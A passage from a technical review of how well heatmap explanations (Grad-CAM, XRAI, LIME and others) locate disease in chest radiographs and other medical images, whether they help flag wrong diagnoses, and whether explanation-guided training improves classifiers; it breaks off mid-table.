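Scoring only true positives can also be unfair to a more sensitive classifier. Suppose 100 films contain nodules, and one classifier flags the 50 most obvious, with a mean IoU of 0.30. A second classifier does equally well on those and also flags 30 fainter nodules, with a mean IoU of 0.10. Its average over true positives falls to 0.225, even though it is at least as good as the first classifier on every film. If missed nodules score zero, the second classifier averages 0.18 over all 100 films and the first averages 0.15.

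The CheXlocalize team also found that maps matched outlines better when the classifier was more confident, with a rank correlation of 0.285 over all findings. That figure includes missed findings and false alarms. Some of the correlation comes from the scoring, because the team blanked any map for which the classifier's probability was below a threshold, and a blanked map automatically gets zero. Among true positives, confidence was significantly related to the hit rate for only four of the ten findings.

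### Heatmaps against an average outline

Arun and colleagues tested whether heatmaps locate disease better than a fixed image does. They averaged the outlines from their training and validation images into a single mask, brightest where the disease most often occurs, and used it as the "heatmap" for every test patient. For a stronger comparison, they also trained a U-Net to draw outlines and a RetinaNet to draw boxes, both directly from the location marks.

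The study tested eight heatmap methods on two collections of chest X-rays. The pneumothorax collection (SIIM-ACR) had 246 positive test films with outlines, and the pneumonia collection had 601 with boxes. The table gives the mean area under the precision-recall curve for heatmaps from an InceptionV3 classifier.

| | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Worst heatmap method (smoothed integrated gradients) | 0.024 | 0.160 |
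| Best heatmap method (XRAI) | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Average mask | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Network trained on outlines or boxes | 0.404 | 0.596 |

XRAI, which scores whole regions instead of single pixels, was the only method that beat the average mask on either collection. For pneumothorax, Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM did not differ significantly from the average mask, and the other four methods were significantly worse. A map can therefore score fairly well just by highlighting where a disease usually appears.

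The comparison with the U-Net shows that the films contain enough information for much better localisation, but it does not show that the heatmaps are bad explanations, because only the U-Net learned to reproduce outlines. Arun and colleagues recommend using a detection or segmentation network to locate disease. They also point out that a chest tube can help a classifier while lying mostly outside the outline, so a heatmap may score low because it shows what the classifier used.

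Qiu also tested the effect of position by moving the box around each heatmap without changing its size. For each finding, the heatmap had to beat the best of three controls: a shifted box, a randomly placed box and a box in the centre of the film. Class activation maps and Grad-CAM did so for only two to four of seven findings on NIH films, depending on the method and network, and for two of eight on CheXlocalize. Three radiologists beat the controls on four to seven findings, so the test is difficult but can be passed.

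Including cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart) inflates the average success rate. The heart is always in roughly the same place, so one of the control boxes passed on every film under a lenient rule. Without cardiomegaly, the class activation map's average fell from 0.49 to 0.42.

### Randomised and retrained networks

A map should also depend on what the network has learned. Arun and colleagues repeated Adebayo and colleagues' randomisation test on chest radiographs. They compared maps using the structural similarity index, which is 1 for identical pictures and 0 for pictures with no structure in common. A method passed if its maps from the original and randomised networks were less similar than its maps of two different patients.

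Five of the eight methods failed on pneumothorax and two failed on pneumonia. XRAI failed on both, although it had the best localisation scores. Part of its success may therefore come from how it divides up the image rather than from what the classifier has learned.

Guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM passed the test on both collections, although they had failed Adebayo and colleagues' version. This weakens the case against the guided Grad-CAM maps that Venugopal and colleagues used to calculate their explainability failure ratio. However, Arun and colleagues' pass mark may be too lenient for methods that trace edges. Chest radiographs look alike, so edge maps of two patients may be similar, and a map from a randomised network could pass while still closely resembling the original.

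They then tested repeatability by training the same kind of network twice and comparing the two sets of maps, and reproducibility by comparing maps from InceptionV3 and DenseNet-121.

| Structural similarity | Repeatability, pneumothorax | Reproducibility, pneumothorax | Repeatability, pneumonia | Reproducibility, pneumonia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XRAI (best) | 0.643 | 0.487 | 0.836 | 0.754 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.176 | higher than its repeatability | 0.270 | 0.184 |
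| Network trained on location marks | 0.976 | not applicable | 0.802 | not applicable |

The U-Net's figure of 0.976 probably overstates its advantage, because most of each image it produces is blank, and two blank areas count as identical. Two networks with equal accuracy may rely on different evidence, in which case their maps should differ, so low repeatability is not necessarily a fault in the method. But low repeatability does mean that a developer who retrains a classifier cannot assume the earlier localisation score still applies.

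No method passed all of Arun and colleagues' tests. Venkatesh, Mutasa and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient-Based Saliency Maps Are Not Trustworthy Visual Explanations*, also found that no method met all four criteria on classifiers of bone and joint images. XRAI passed the sensitivity test there, so a method's result on chest films may not hold for other kinds of images.

### Whether the map changes when the output does

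Zhang, Chao and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Trustworthiness of Saliency Methods in Radiology AI*, left outlines out of the comparison. They made subtle changes to images and checked whether the heatmap and the classifier's output changed together. They used 191,229 chest radiographs, 7,022 brain MRI images and seven heatmap methods. *Prediction–Saliency Correlation (PSC) for evaluating saliency methods in radiology AI* (2023), a summary of the work, describes the procedure:

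1. To test sensitivity, alter images so that the classifier's output changes. To test robustness, alter them so that the heatmap changes.
2. For each image, measure how far the output moved and how far the heatmap moved, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions.
3. Calculate the correlation between the two. A value of 1 means that large changes in the output always come with large changes in the map.

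On chest radiographs, the highest correlation for any method was 0.25 in the sensitivity test (95% interval 0.12 to 0.38) and 0.12 in the robustness test (0.0 to 0.25). Zhang and colleagues also altered images for a commercial prototype without access to its internal workings. The prototype's AUROC fell by 8.6% while its heatmaps stayed the same. Two radiologists who viewed 270 pairs of images identified the altered ones less than 44.8% of the time, so a doctor would probably not notice such changes.

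These results are evidence against the heatmap methods themselves. Inaccurate outlines cannot explain them, and neither can a classifier that relies on the wrong evidence, because a faithful map should change with the output whatever evidence the classifier uses. But the researchers designed the alterations to change the output or the map, and methods that fail on altered images may do better on ordinary ones.

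### Recent vision-language models

In *XBENCH*, Luo, Shu and colleagues (2025) tested seven models trained to match images with text. They gave each model the name or description of a finding, without training it for that task, and compared its heatmap with radiologists' marks in seven collections of chest radiographs. The table gives results for CLIP, which was trained on everyday images and captions, and CARZero, the best of the models designed for chest radiographs. All values are percentages.

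| Collection | CLIP, hit rate | CARZero, hit rate | CLIP, IoU | CARZero, IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia (RSNA) | 7.4 | 83.7 | 12.0 | 36.5 |
| NIH, 8 findings | 7.4 | 61.6 | 7.1 | 28.0 |
| VinDr-CXR, 21 findings | 2.5 | 39.1 | 4.3 | 22.3 |
| CheXlocalize, 13 findings | 3.2 | 33.4 | 4.3 | 15.5 |
| Pneumothorax (SIIM-ACR) | 0.5 | 5.6 | 1.6 | 2.8 |

The IoU figures are generous because they use the best cut-off found by a search. Even so, some of the maps contain little information. CLIP has exactly the same IoU as a second model, BiomedCLIP, on both pneumonia (11.97%) and pneumothorax (1.64%), probably because the best cut-off for both models was zero, so their maps covered the whole film. IoU then equals the share of the film inside the radiologist's mark.

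If so, a randomly placed point would land inside the outlined area about 12% of the time for pneumonia and 1.6% for pneumothorax. CLIP's heatmap peaks landed there less often than that for both conditions, while CARZero's 5.6% for pneumothorax is about three times the chance rate. These rates suggest that the worst heatmaps in Arun and colleagues' experiment, which scored 0.160 and 0.024 on these two collections, were also close to chance.

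Luo and colleagues found that models which recognised findings better also tended to locate them better, with an R² of 0.92 between AUROC and hit rate. Even with this strong overall relationship, particular findings can be located poorly. For support devices in CheXlocalize, an AUROC of 0.969 came with a hit rate of 0.355. A high R² also doesn't show that localisation is accurate, and CARZero, the best model, missed in about two thirds of the CheXlocalize cases.

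### Small lesions in the retina

Heatmaps can be even less accurate outside chest imaging. Verma, Krishna and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Diabetic Retinopathy Classification Using Vision Foundation Models*, trained networks to recognise retinal damage caused by diabetes. A version of DINOv2, a vision transformer pretrained on unlabelled images, had an AUROC of 0.758 on test images from the training collection and 0.907 on images from another collection. They compared its heatmaps with experts' outlines on 49 correctly classified images, combining the outlines of four kinds of lesion into one mask per image.

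Grad-CAM's peak hit a lesion in 6 of the 49 images (12%), and the peak of HiResCAM, a variant, hit one in 8 (16%). The difference was not significant, and the two methods shared only two hits. For microaneurysms, tiny bulges in the retina's blood vessels, Grad-CAM had no hits and HiResCAM had one. Both methods had a mean Dice coefficient of 0.13.

The maps had 16 by 16 cells, each 14 pixels wide, which is coarse for such small lesions. The training labels may also have contributed to the poor match. The collection recorded the disease once for each patient, and Verma and colleagues gave that label to both eyes. If only one eye was affected, the network learned from a healthy retina labelled as diseased. All the outlined images showed disease, so a network that labelled every image as diseased would also have classified them correctly. The 49 correct answers are therefore weak evidence that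 the network had found the lesions.

### How much the outlines contribute

Even a perfect map would not match every outline, because radiologists disagree. In CheXlocalize, the highest IoU between radiologists for any finding was 0.72, for cardiomegaly. Disagreement lowers IoU most for thin shapes. If two radiologists each draw a 5-millimetre strip along the edge of a collapsed lung, and one strip is 2 millimetres further out, the IoU is 3/7, or 0.43.

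Hit rates are less sensitive to such differences. In Chapagai and colleagues' comparison, radiologists missed the outline in 11.2% of cases and DenseNet-121 missed it in 42.5%. If disagreement between radiologists affected the classifier's maps equally often, it would explain about a quarter of the classifier's misses.

The NIH collection does not allow this estimate because, as Qiu notes, only one radiologist drew each box. Even outlines that agree can leave out legitimate secondary signs, such as a displaced windpipe.

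### How much the heatmap method contributes

How well a heatmap matches the outlines depends heavily on the method used to make it, even when the network and outlines stay the same. For pneumothorax, Arun and colleagues found areas under the precision-recall curve ranging from 0.024 to 0.224 across eight methods. *In-Depth Evaluation of Saliency Maps for Interpreting Convolutional Neural Network Decisions* reports that, in a comparison of 20 glaucoma classifiers, maps from Grad-CAM and occlusion correlated little with each other or with maps from other methods. Maps that differ this much cannot all show everything the network used.

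The method with the best overlap is not necessarily the most faithful. Qiu's method, PACE, multiplies a class activation map by a second map showing how unusual each part of the film is compared with 1,000 other films. The second map comes from a separate network that never saw a diagnostic label. PACE's median box was 1.4 times the area of the radiologist's, far smaller than the ordinary class activation map's, and PACE improved IoU at strict thresholds. But when Qiu tested faithfulness by measuring the effect of covering parts of the film, PACE was the least faithful of the three methods. The classifier had not changed, so the better overlap came from information that the classifier did not use.

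Xiong and colleagues' filtered cases provide better evidence against the heatmaps. In these cases, the model needed the region inside the outlined box, but Grad-CAM's overlap with the box was still low. A shortcut outside the box is unlikely to explain this, so the remaining explanations are the heatmap method, the box and the choice of cut-off.

### Separating the three causes

The CheXlocalize team concluded that its results could not show whether the classifier or the heatmap method was at fault. Synthetic images could help, because the researcher decides where the evidence is. An experiment might work like this:

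1. Insert artificial nodules into normal films at known positions, and make sure that nothing else in the films predicts the label. This removes disagreement about the outline.
2. Train a classifier, then erase the nodules from test films to confirm that its output falls. This establishes that it uses them.
3. Measure the heatmap's hit rate on the nodules. Misses are now the fault of the heatmap method.
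4. Repeat the experiment with a marker in the corner as the only feature that predicts the label, and with nodules that are unrelated to it. Hits on the nodules are now coincidences.

If *h* is the hit rate from step 3 and *c* is the rate from step 4, the hit rate on real films is roughly

observed hit rate = *s* × *h* + (1 − *s*) × *c*

where *s* is the share of cases in which the classifier relies on the finding. Rearranging gives *s* = (observed − *c*)/(*h* − *c*).

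Suppose *c* is 0.10 and the observed rate is 0.575, as it is for DenseNet-121. The classifier then relies on the finding in 95% of cases if *h* is 0.60, but in only 68% if *h* is 0.80. The same localisation score could therefore come from a sound classifier with a mediocre heatmap method, or from a classifier that often relies on something other than the finding.

The estimate would be rough, because artificial nodules are probably easier to locate than real disease and radiologists' disagreement would lower *h* on real films. Lago and colleagues' synthetic mammograms already provide exact lesion positions, but the team used them to test a detector trained on locations. Testing a classifier trained only on study-level labels would also require the second step, because knowing where a lesion is does not show that the classifier used it.

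## Whether a heatmap can show that a particular diagnosis is wrong

Localisation scores summarise a classifier's heatmaps over hundreds of films, but a doctor has to decide about one patient. If correct diagnoses usually come with heatmaps that highlight a sensible place, a heatmap that highlights a strange place should mean the diagnosis is more likely than usual to be wrong. A doctor can notice such a heatmap without knowing the true diagnosis, so the idea is attractive to a hospital that has just installed a classifier and has no labelled films of its own.

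Heatmaps highlight the wrong region in some misdiagnoses and the right one in others, so their value for detecting errors depends on how often each happens. *Ulcerative Colitis, LAIR1 and TOX2 Expression, and Colorectal Cancer* describes a network for microscope images of bowel tissue and attributes some of its few errors to a focus on the wrong region, which Grad-CAM showed. *A Curriculum Learning Strategy to Enhance the Accuracy of Classification* reports some chest radiographs in which the class activation maps highlighted the right spot but the classifier mistook nodules for consolidation and vice versa.

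### A warning that needs no label

Evaluators can test whether heatmaps reveal wrong diagnoses by scoring how sensible each heatmap's location is, then checking whether correct decisions score higher than wrong ones. Researchers call this failure detection and usually measure it with an AUROC computed over the classifier's decisions, not over patients. This AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct decision scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Suppose three correct decisions have heatmap scores of 1.8, 1.6 and 1.3, and two wrong decisions have scores of 1.7 and 1.2. The correct decision scores higher in four of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.67. A score that carries no information about correctness has an AUROC of 0.5.

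A simpler way to flag a diagnosis that may be wrong is to use the classifier's own output, which already gives a rough measure of confidence with little extra computation. Jaeger, Lüth and Klein (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, compared many ways of scoring confidence and found that the simplest, the probability the network assigns to its chosen class, did best overall. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022) likewise found that none of the more advanced scores consistently beat this baseline on medical images.

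Confidence scores are a baseline that is hard to beat but not very good. *Understanding Silent Failures in Medical Image Classification* (Bungert and Kobelke, 2023) tested them on four biomedical tasks, including cases where the data came from a different source than the training images. None of the scores could reliably prevent silent failures, which are errors made without any sign of doubt. Heatmaps could therefore help, and a fair test would measure whether they improve error detection beyond what confidence scores achieve alone.

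### Anatomical enrichment

Chapagai and colleagues ran this test on a large scale in November 2026. They tested their two NIH-trained networks, DenseNet-121 and the vision transformer, on 21,834 other NIH films, 720 from Stanford and 3,000 from Hanoi. Each pair of a film and a finding counted as one decision, for a total of 303,768 per network. The main analysis covered the decisions in which a network flagged a finding, where an error is a false positive.

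The hit rate, on which their Grad-CAM maps fell well short of radiologists, cannot serve as a warning. It requires an outline, and when a flag is a false positive there is no finding to outline. The team needed a reference that every film provides, so they used the chest itself. Software traced the lungs and heart, and they drew a single region around them, slightly enlarged to take in the lower corners of the lungs, where fluid collects. Anatomical enrichment is then

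E = (share of the heatmap's brightness inside the chest region) / (share of the image that the region covers)

If the region covers half the film and contains 80% of the heatmap's brightness, E is 0.80/0.50 = 1.6. A heatmap that is equally bright everywhere has an E of 1.

E is divided by the chest's share of the film because hospitals frame the chest differently. If the chest fills 70% of the film at another hospital, a uniform map puts 70% of its brightness there, and E is still 1. This only partly corrects for framing. A map entirely within the chest scores 2 on the first film, where the chest fills half the area, and 1.43 on the second, so tighter framing lowers a good map's score even when the classifier behaves identically.

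The team measured confidence by the margin, the distance between the output and the decision threshold on the log-odds scale. An output of 0.6 with a threshold of 0.3 has a margin of 0.41 − (−0.85), or about 1.25. They also recorded how much the output changed when they mirrored the film left to right, since an unstable answer may be wrong.

### Results at three sites

The table gives the failure-detection AUROC for flags.

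| | NIH | Stanford | Hanoi |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121, margin | 0.646 | 0.607 | 0.685 |
| DenseNet-121, enrichment | 0.484 | 0.487 | 0.618 |
| Vision transformer, margin | 0.660 | 0.656 | 0.681 |
| Vision transformer, enrichment | 0.524 | 0.536 | 0.522 |

Enrichment identified wrong flags about as well as chance, except for DenseNet-121 in Hanoi, and even there the margin did better. The margin is only a modest signal, but a hospital could use it. In Hanoi, 56.6% of DenseNet-121's flags were wrong. Keeping only the more confident half lowered this to 42.1%, while keeping the half with the highest enrichment lowered it to 50.3%. At the NIH, selecting by enrichment slightly raised the share of wrong flags, from 63.6% to 64.8%.

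Chapagai and colleagues then tested whether adding enrichment to confidence better predicts whether a decision is correct. They fitted two formulas on half of the NIH test patients, one using the margin and the mirror-image check and the other also using enrichment, and compared them on the other half and at the other sites. For flags, the largest improvement in AUROC was 0.005, and the confidence intervals exclude a gain above 0.011 for either network at any site. For DenseNet-121 in Hanoi, adding enrichment lowered the AUROC from 0.669 to 0.646.

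Grad-CAM is not obviously the problem. The maps of both networks changed almost completely when the team randomised the last layer of weights, so the maps depended on what the networks had learned. LIME and SHAP, which the team ran on up to 500 films per site, gave similar results. For DenseNet-121, their enrichment scores were at or below chance at the NIH (0.496 and 0.454) and somewhat above it in Hanoi (0.600 and 0.556). For the transformer, they were between 0.470 and 0.544 at every site.

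### A relation that changes with the hospital

The formula fitted at the NIH made DenseNet-121's results worse in Hanoi because it gave enrichment a small negative weight. Among NIH flags with similar confidence, those with maps more concentrated on the chest were slightly more often wrong. In Hanoi, such flags were more often right, so the negative weight shifted the formula's predictions in the wrong direction.

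Chapagai and colleagues call this a reversal, which may be too strong a word for the NIH result, where enrichment alone scored 0.484 with an interval that reaches 0.502. A cautious reading is that there was hardly any relation at the NIH and a moderate one in Hanoi. Either way, a hospital that adopts a heatmap check from elsewhere cannot know in advance whether it will help or harm.

Much of the change probably comes from the mix of findings. Suppose a classifier's flags for cardiomegaly always have an enrichment of 1.9 and its flags for infiltration (a hazy shadow in the lung) always have 1.3, and a hospital has 100 of each. If 80 of the cardiomegaly flags and 20 of the infiltration flags are correct, the failure-detection AUROC of enrichment is 0.80. If 20 of the cardiomegaly flags and 80 of the infiltration flags are correct, it is 0.20. In both cases, enrichment can't distinguish correct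 flags from incorrect ones for the same finding.

The real figures resemble the first of these hospitals. In Hanoi, DenseNet-121's median enrichment was 1.94 for cardiomegaly and 1.33 for infiltration. It flagged infiltration on 195 films there, but only 58 films in the set had it, so at least 137 of those flags were wrong. That is more than a fifth of all its wrong flags in Hanoi. Within single findings, enrichment did better than chance in only 3 of 20 combinations of finding and site for DenseNet-121 and in none of 23 for the transformer. The margin did better than chance in 14 of those combinations for DenseNet-121 and 18 for the transformer.

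The labels may also have contributed. Software extracted the NIH labels from reports, so some NIH "false positives" are probably real findings missing from the labels, and their heatmaps would look like those of true positives. In Hanoi, five radiologists agreed on each label.

Refitting the formula with local labels from the Hanoi films did little to improve the check. Enrichment got a positive weight, but the AUROC for DenseNet-121's flags rose by only 0.009, with an interval from −0.008 to 0.024.

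### What a class activation map adds to the score

For networks like DenseNet-121, the average of a class activation map over its cells is the class score minus a constant called the bias, z_c − b_c. Adding up all H × W cells therefore gives HW times as much. With Ā_k for the average of feature map *k*, the steps are

Σ_(u,v) M_c(u,v) = Σ_k w_kc Σ_(u,v) A_k(u,v) = HW Σ_k w_kc Ā_k = HW(z_c − b_c)

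On a 10 by 10 grid, a score of 1.2 and a bias of −0.8 mean that the heatmap's values add up to 100 × (1.2 − (−0.8)) = 200. Because this total follows from the score, a doctor who is reassured by a bright map is counting the classifier's confidence twice.

The identity does not determine where the brightness lies, so the score would be the same whether the 200 sat in eight cells over a nodule or eight cells over a shoulder. Location could therefore carry information that confidence lacks, and for flags, enrichment and the margin were almost uncorrelated. Enrichment still failed, because where the evidence lay had little to do with whether the flag was correct. Chapagai and colleagues point out that a confident false positive needs strong evidence for the finding, and that this evidence lies in the chest, just as it does for a true positive.

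The identity applies only to the full map, including the negative cells that Grad-CAM sets to zero. If the positive cells add up to 300 and the negative ones to −100, the displayed map totals 300, while the full map totals 200. The identity also does not apply to the vision transformer, which has no averaging step. Enrichment was just as unhelpful for the transformer, so the negative result does not depend on the identity.

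### The chest is not the lesion

Enrichment tests whether a heatmap highlights the chest, not whether it highlights the lesion. A map that highlights a chest drain, a skin fold over the lung or the healthy lung opposite a collapsed one can score as high as a map that highlights the finding. *Explainable Deep Learning for COVID-19 and Pneumonia Classification in Chest X-ray Images*, which measures the overlap between heatmaps and the lungs, also notes that a map can lie in the lungs and still miss the lesion.

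Enrichment can detect a classifier that relies on something outside the chest, such as the side markers in DeGrave and colleagues' COVID-19 films. DenseNet-121 rarely did so, or at least its maps rarely showed it, as fewer than 3% of its flags had an enrichment below 1. The study is therefore strong evidence that checking whether a heatmap focuses on the chest doesn't catch the errors of a reasonably trained chest classifier. It is weaker evidence about checks that use the lesion's expected location.

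A rare warning can also be reliable even when its AUROC is near 0.5. Suppose 60% of flags are wrong, and the heatmap lies outside the chest for 5% of the wrong flags and 1% of the correct ones. As a yes-or-no check for wrong flags, this would have a failure-detection AUROC of only 0.52, but 88% of its warnings would be right. It would miss 19 out of 20 errors, so the absence of a warning would not be reassuring, but a doctor might still want to see the warning when it appears. Testing for this would require measuring the error rate among only the few flags with the lowest enrichment.

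Zain, Mahamud and colleagues (2026), in *Do deep chest X-ray classifiers explain where they look?*, compared heatmaps with boxes around findings instead of with the whole chest. They made 1,528 integrated-gradients maps for three networks on films from the Hanoi collection. They paid special attention to false positives in which the film does show an abnormality but the network names the wrong finding, because the map can then be compared with the box around the real one. In these cases the maps concentrated on the real abnormality, on average 9.8% more than chance would predict. The nodules that a classifier called consolidation fit this pattern. A localisation check cannot catch these errors because the location is right.

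Even for correct diagnoses, at best 15.3% of a map's total brightness lay inside the box. Zain and colleagues conclude that overlap with a box is no evidence that a diagnosis is correct. Their results come from one collection and exclude pneumothorax, consolidation and atelectasis. They also include a DenseNet-121 that narrowly failed a weight-randomisation test, so some of its maps may carry little information about the network.

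Both studies found heatmaps more useful for findings that the classifier missed. Zain and colleagues call a miss "attentive" if the map highlighted the finding anyway. Attentive misses made up 51.4% of one network's misses and included every missed cardiomegaly, which is less surprising than it sounds, since the heart is large and always in the middle of the film. Chapagai and colleagues saw a similar pattern in findings that DenseNet-121 did not flag. As a measure for detecting failures, enrichment had an AUROC of 0.351 at the NIH, 0.300 at Stanford and 0.221 in Hanoi. Values this far below 0.5 are still informative, because they show that maps were more concentrated on the chest for missed findings than for true negatives.

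The evidence for these missed findings fell just short of the threshold, and the margin already identified most of them. Enrichment still helped here, though nowhere else. After refitting with local labels, it raised the AUROC for missed findings by 0.030 for DenseNet-121 and 0.052 for the transformer at Stanford, and by 0.024 for DenseNet-121 in Hanoi. The formula fitted at the NIH produced almost none of this gain.

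### Informative plausibility

*Guidelines and Evaluation of Clinical Explainable AI in Medical Image Analysis* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2022) formally requires informative plausibility, which means that a doctor's judgment of how plausible an explanation is should help to tell right decisions from wrong ones. It does not require explanations to match what a doctor expects, because a developer could tune a method to produce agreeable pictures, and doctors would then trust wrong decisions more. The guidelines put faithfulness ahead of informative plausibility.

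They tested 16 heatmap methods on networks that grade gliomas (a type of brain tumour) as lower-grade or high-grade, and 12 of them on networks that identify knee lesions. Each patient has several kinds of MRI image, and a network may rely more on some than on others. Their plausibility score takes the share of the heatmap's brightness inside the annotated lesion, s_m, for each kind of image *m*, and weights it by how much that kind contributes to the network's performance, φ_m:

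MSFI = Σ_m φ_m s_m / Σ_m φ_m

Modality-specific feature importance (MSFI) is a weighted average, across image types, of the share of heatmap brightness that falls inside the tumour. For example, if one image type has a weight of 0.6 and half of its heatmap's brightness is in the tumour, and another has a weight of 0.2 and a tenth of its brightness there, the score is (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1)/(0.6 + 0.2) = 0.40.

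The glioma task suits this question well because every patient has a tumour, so there is a tumour outline to compare with the heatmap whether the predicted grade is right or wrong. Jin and colleagues used the Mann–Whitney test to compare the heatmap scores of right and wrong predictions. The test's statistic is the failure-detection AUROC multiplied by the number of pairs of one right and one wrong prediction, so they were asking the same question as the chest study, with a tumour outline in place of the chest.

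For six of the 16 methods, right predictions scored significantly higher than wrong ones. The gap was largest for occlusion, with a median of 0.55 for right predictions and 0.24 for wrong ones. This is the best quantitative support in any of these studies for the idea that a heatmap can reveal a wrong diagnosis. But the two groups overlapped so much that a doctor could not have used an individual patient's map to tell whether the diagnosis was right.

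Part of the gap also came from the mix of cases, as in Hanoi. Every method gave high-grade tumours higher scores than lower-grade ones, whether the network's decision was right or wrong. Among patients whom the networks graded as high-grade, only occlusion and feature ablation, which also works by removing parts of the image, still separated correct decisions from wrong ones. No method did so among patients graded as lower-grade.

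On the knee task, none of the 12 methods distinguished correct diagnoses from incorrect ones. This result is less informative because the maps had failed the faithfulness test. Removing the regions they ranked highest harmed the knee networks' performance no more than removing random regions. The result therefore doesn't show whether a faithful map would have signaled a wrong diagnosis.

The glioma scores rose with the network's output probability, with correlations between 0.18 and 0.60 depending on the method. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (2022) reports a similar link between confidence and localisation. Jin and colleagues conclude that heatmaps may mostly reveal what the output already shows, which a doctor can read without the effort of judging a map.

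Doctors might still notice things that a formula misses, but they do not agree on what they see. In *Evaluating Explainable AI on a Multi-Modal Medical Imaging Task*, an earlier paper by Jin, Li and Hamarneh on the glioma networks, six neurosurgeons rated how well heatmaps matched their clinical judgment. Their agreement was 0.16 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The doctors also tended to assume that a heatmap showed exactly what the network had used, and accepted or rejected the network's suggestion on that basis. This tendency may explain why heatmaps did little to protect the clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' trial from a biased model.

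### Errors outside the lung

*Trusting Right Predictions for Wrong Reasons*, the June 2026 comparison of three lung cancer networks, seems to contradict this. Its LIME maps for correct predictions mostly highlighted patches inside the lungs. For every wrong prediction by any of the three networks, the highlighted patches were mainly outside the lungs, over the chest wall or the background. The paper recommends checking heatmaps against anatomical boundaries as a formal step in validation, and rejecting any network that fails this check, however accurate it is.

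The evidence is thin. The networks' accuracies of 97.91%, 98.61% and 93.75% are consistent with a test set of 144 images and three, two and nine errors, or 14 in all. The researchers sorted the images into correct and incorrect before making the maps, then judged the maps by eye without outlining the lungs. Knowing that a prediction is wrong may make its map look more suspicious.

The paper also doesn't count how many correct predictions had maps outside the lungs, and the reliability of such a map as a warning depends on that number. The three networks together would have made about 418 correct predictions. If only one in ten of these had a map outside the lungs, there would be 42 false alarms for 14 real ones.

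The paper's other main result is that the networks' LIME maps differed widely although their predictions agreed, which suggests that a stricter check would be harder. If nearly all the maps for correct predictions lay within the lungs, as the paper says, they must often have highlighted different parts of the lungs. A check that required a map only to fall within the lungs would pass all of these, but one that required it to highlight the tumour would probably pass one network's map and fail another's for the same correct diagnosis.

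### Why the results differ, and what would settle it

The lung cancer study and the chest radiograph study conflict less than their conclusions suggest. The lung cancer study had 14 errors and judged each map informally, while the chest radiograph study used a fixed formula and had 5,908 wrong flags from DenseNet-121 in the NIH half of its evaluation alone. The kinds of error probably differed too. The lung cancer paper does not separate false alarms from missed cancers, and a map for the answer "no cancer" has no lesion to highlight. If such answers were more common among the wrong predictions than among the correct ones, the maps for the wrong predictions would tend to highlight other areas for a reason unrelated to the error. The lung cancer networks, trained on a collection of only 1,190 images, may also have relied on the background more often than DenseNet-121 did. Checking whether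 a map highlights the relevant anatomy would then work for them but not for a better-trained classifier.

The large study deserves most of the weight on its own question, and leaves a narrower one open.

 

The size of an explanation, as well as its location, could warn that a diagnosis is wrong. *Efficiently Computing Compact Formal Explanations* (2024) measured size as the number of pixels needed to guarantee a network's answer. On 500 correct and 500 wrong predictions each for handwritten digits and traffic signs, size separated right from wrong about as well as confidence did. Those images are far simpler than radiographs, and nobody has shown that the result carries over. Chapagai and colleagues suggest that disagreement between heatmap methods could also be a warning. They found large disagreement in their data but did not test whether it signals a wrong diagnosis.

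A study that settled the matter for location would need several things that no study so far combines:

1. **Classifiers with known faults.** One should rely on a planted marker outside the chest and another on something inside it, such as a drain. If the check misses both, it is useless, and if it catches only the first, its limits are clear.
2. **Maps that have passed a test of faithfulness** on each of these classifiers, so that a failure is not the fault of the heatmap method.
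3. **A reference finer than the chest.** A separate detector could mark where the flagged finding might plausibly be, or radiologists could judge the maps without knowing which flags were correct.
4. **Comparisons within each finding and hospital**, against the classifier's confidence, with a separate error rate for the few per cent of flags that have the worst maps.

Meeting the fourth requirement takes a large sample. A study needs roughly 520 correct and 520 wrong flags for each finding at each hospital to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a failure-detection AUROC of 0.55 from 0.50. In Hanoi, DenseNet-121 produced 1,160 flags across all findings.

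A hospital that wanted to use such a check would also need its own labelled films, because the relation between heatmaps and errors may differ from that at the hospital where the check was developed. Chapagai and colleagues argue that the hospital would benefit more from using those films to reset decision thresholds, such as the oedema threshold that had failed at Stanford.

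## Whether training a classifier to look at the finding makes it more reliable

If heatmaps that miss the finding are a sign of a bad classifier, then training a classifier until its heatmaps highlight the finding should improve it, at least at new hospitals, where some shortcuts stop working. Researchers have tried this since 2017 and call it explanation-guided training. It has usually produced better heatmaps. Whether it has produced better classifiers is much less clear, and seems to depend on how researchers use the radiologist's outline of the finding.

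### A penalty for evidence outside the outline

Cross-entropy has no term for location, so guided training adds one. The loss in *Learning from the Right Regions* is typical:

L_total = L_cls + α L_exp

L_cls is the classification loss, L_exp is the penalty, and α is a weight that the developer chooses. For each finding in a training film, the software calculates the penalty as follows:

1. It makes a Grad-CAM map for that finding and rescales it to run from 0 to 1.
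2. It sets every value below 0.5 to zero. Call the result G.
3. It calculates the share of G that lies outside the radiologist's boxes for that finding. With M equal to 1 inside a box and 0 elsewhere, the penalty is 1 − Σ G·M / Σ G.

Suppose a film is divided into 100 squares, 10 of them inside the box. Inside the box, the map has two squares at 1.0 and three at 0.2. Outside it, four squares are at 0.6 and twenty at 0.1. Only the values of 1.0 and 0.6 are above the cut-off, so G adds up to 2.0 inside and 2.4 outside, and the penalty is 2.4/4.4 = 0.55. If the classifier's output is 0.9, its cross-entropy is 0.11. With α at 1, the total loss is 0.66, most of it from the penalty.

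The same map also yields three scores. Top-saliency precision is the share of the surviving brightness inside the box, here 0.45. All-saliency precision is the share of all the brightness inside the box, here 2.6/7.0 = 0.37. Annotation coverage is the share of boxes that the map reaches at all, and this box counts as covered.

### Moving the evidence or only the map

If a pneumothorax classifier responds to chest drains, its map lies over the drain and the penalty is high. Training can reduce the penalty by making the network respond to the edge of the collapsed lung instead, or by shifting its response to the drain to another cell of the grid. The second is possible because each cell depends on a wide neighbourhood, so earlier layers can carry the signal across. This is easier still in a vision transformer, because the patches exchange information throughout the network, before the final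 block from which *Learning from the Right Regions* takes its maps.

Here is a simplified example, in which the class score is the sum of two cells:

| | Cell over drain | Cell over lung edge | Class score | Penalty | Score after removing the drain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
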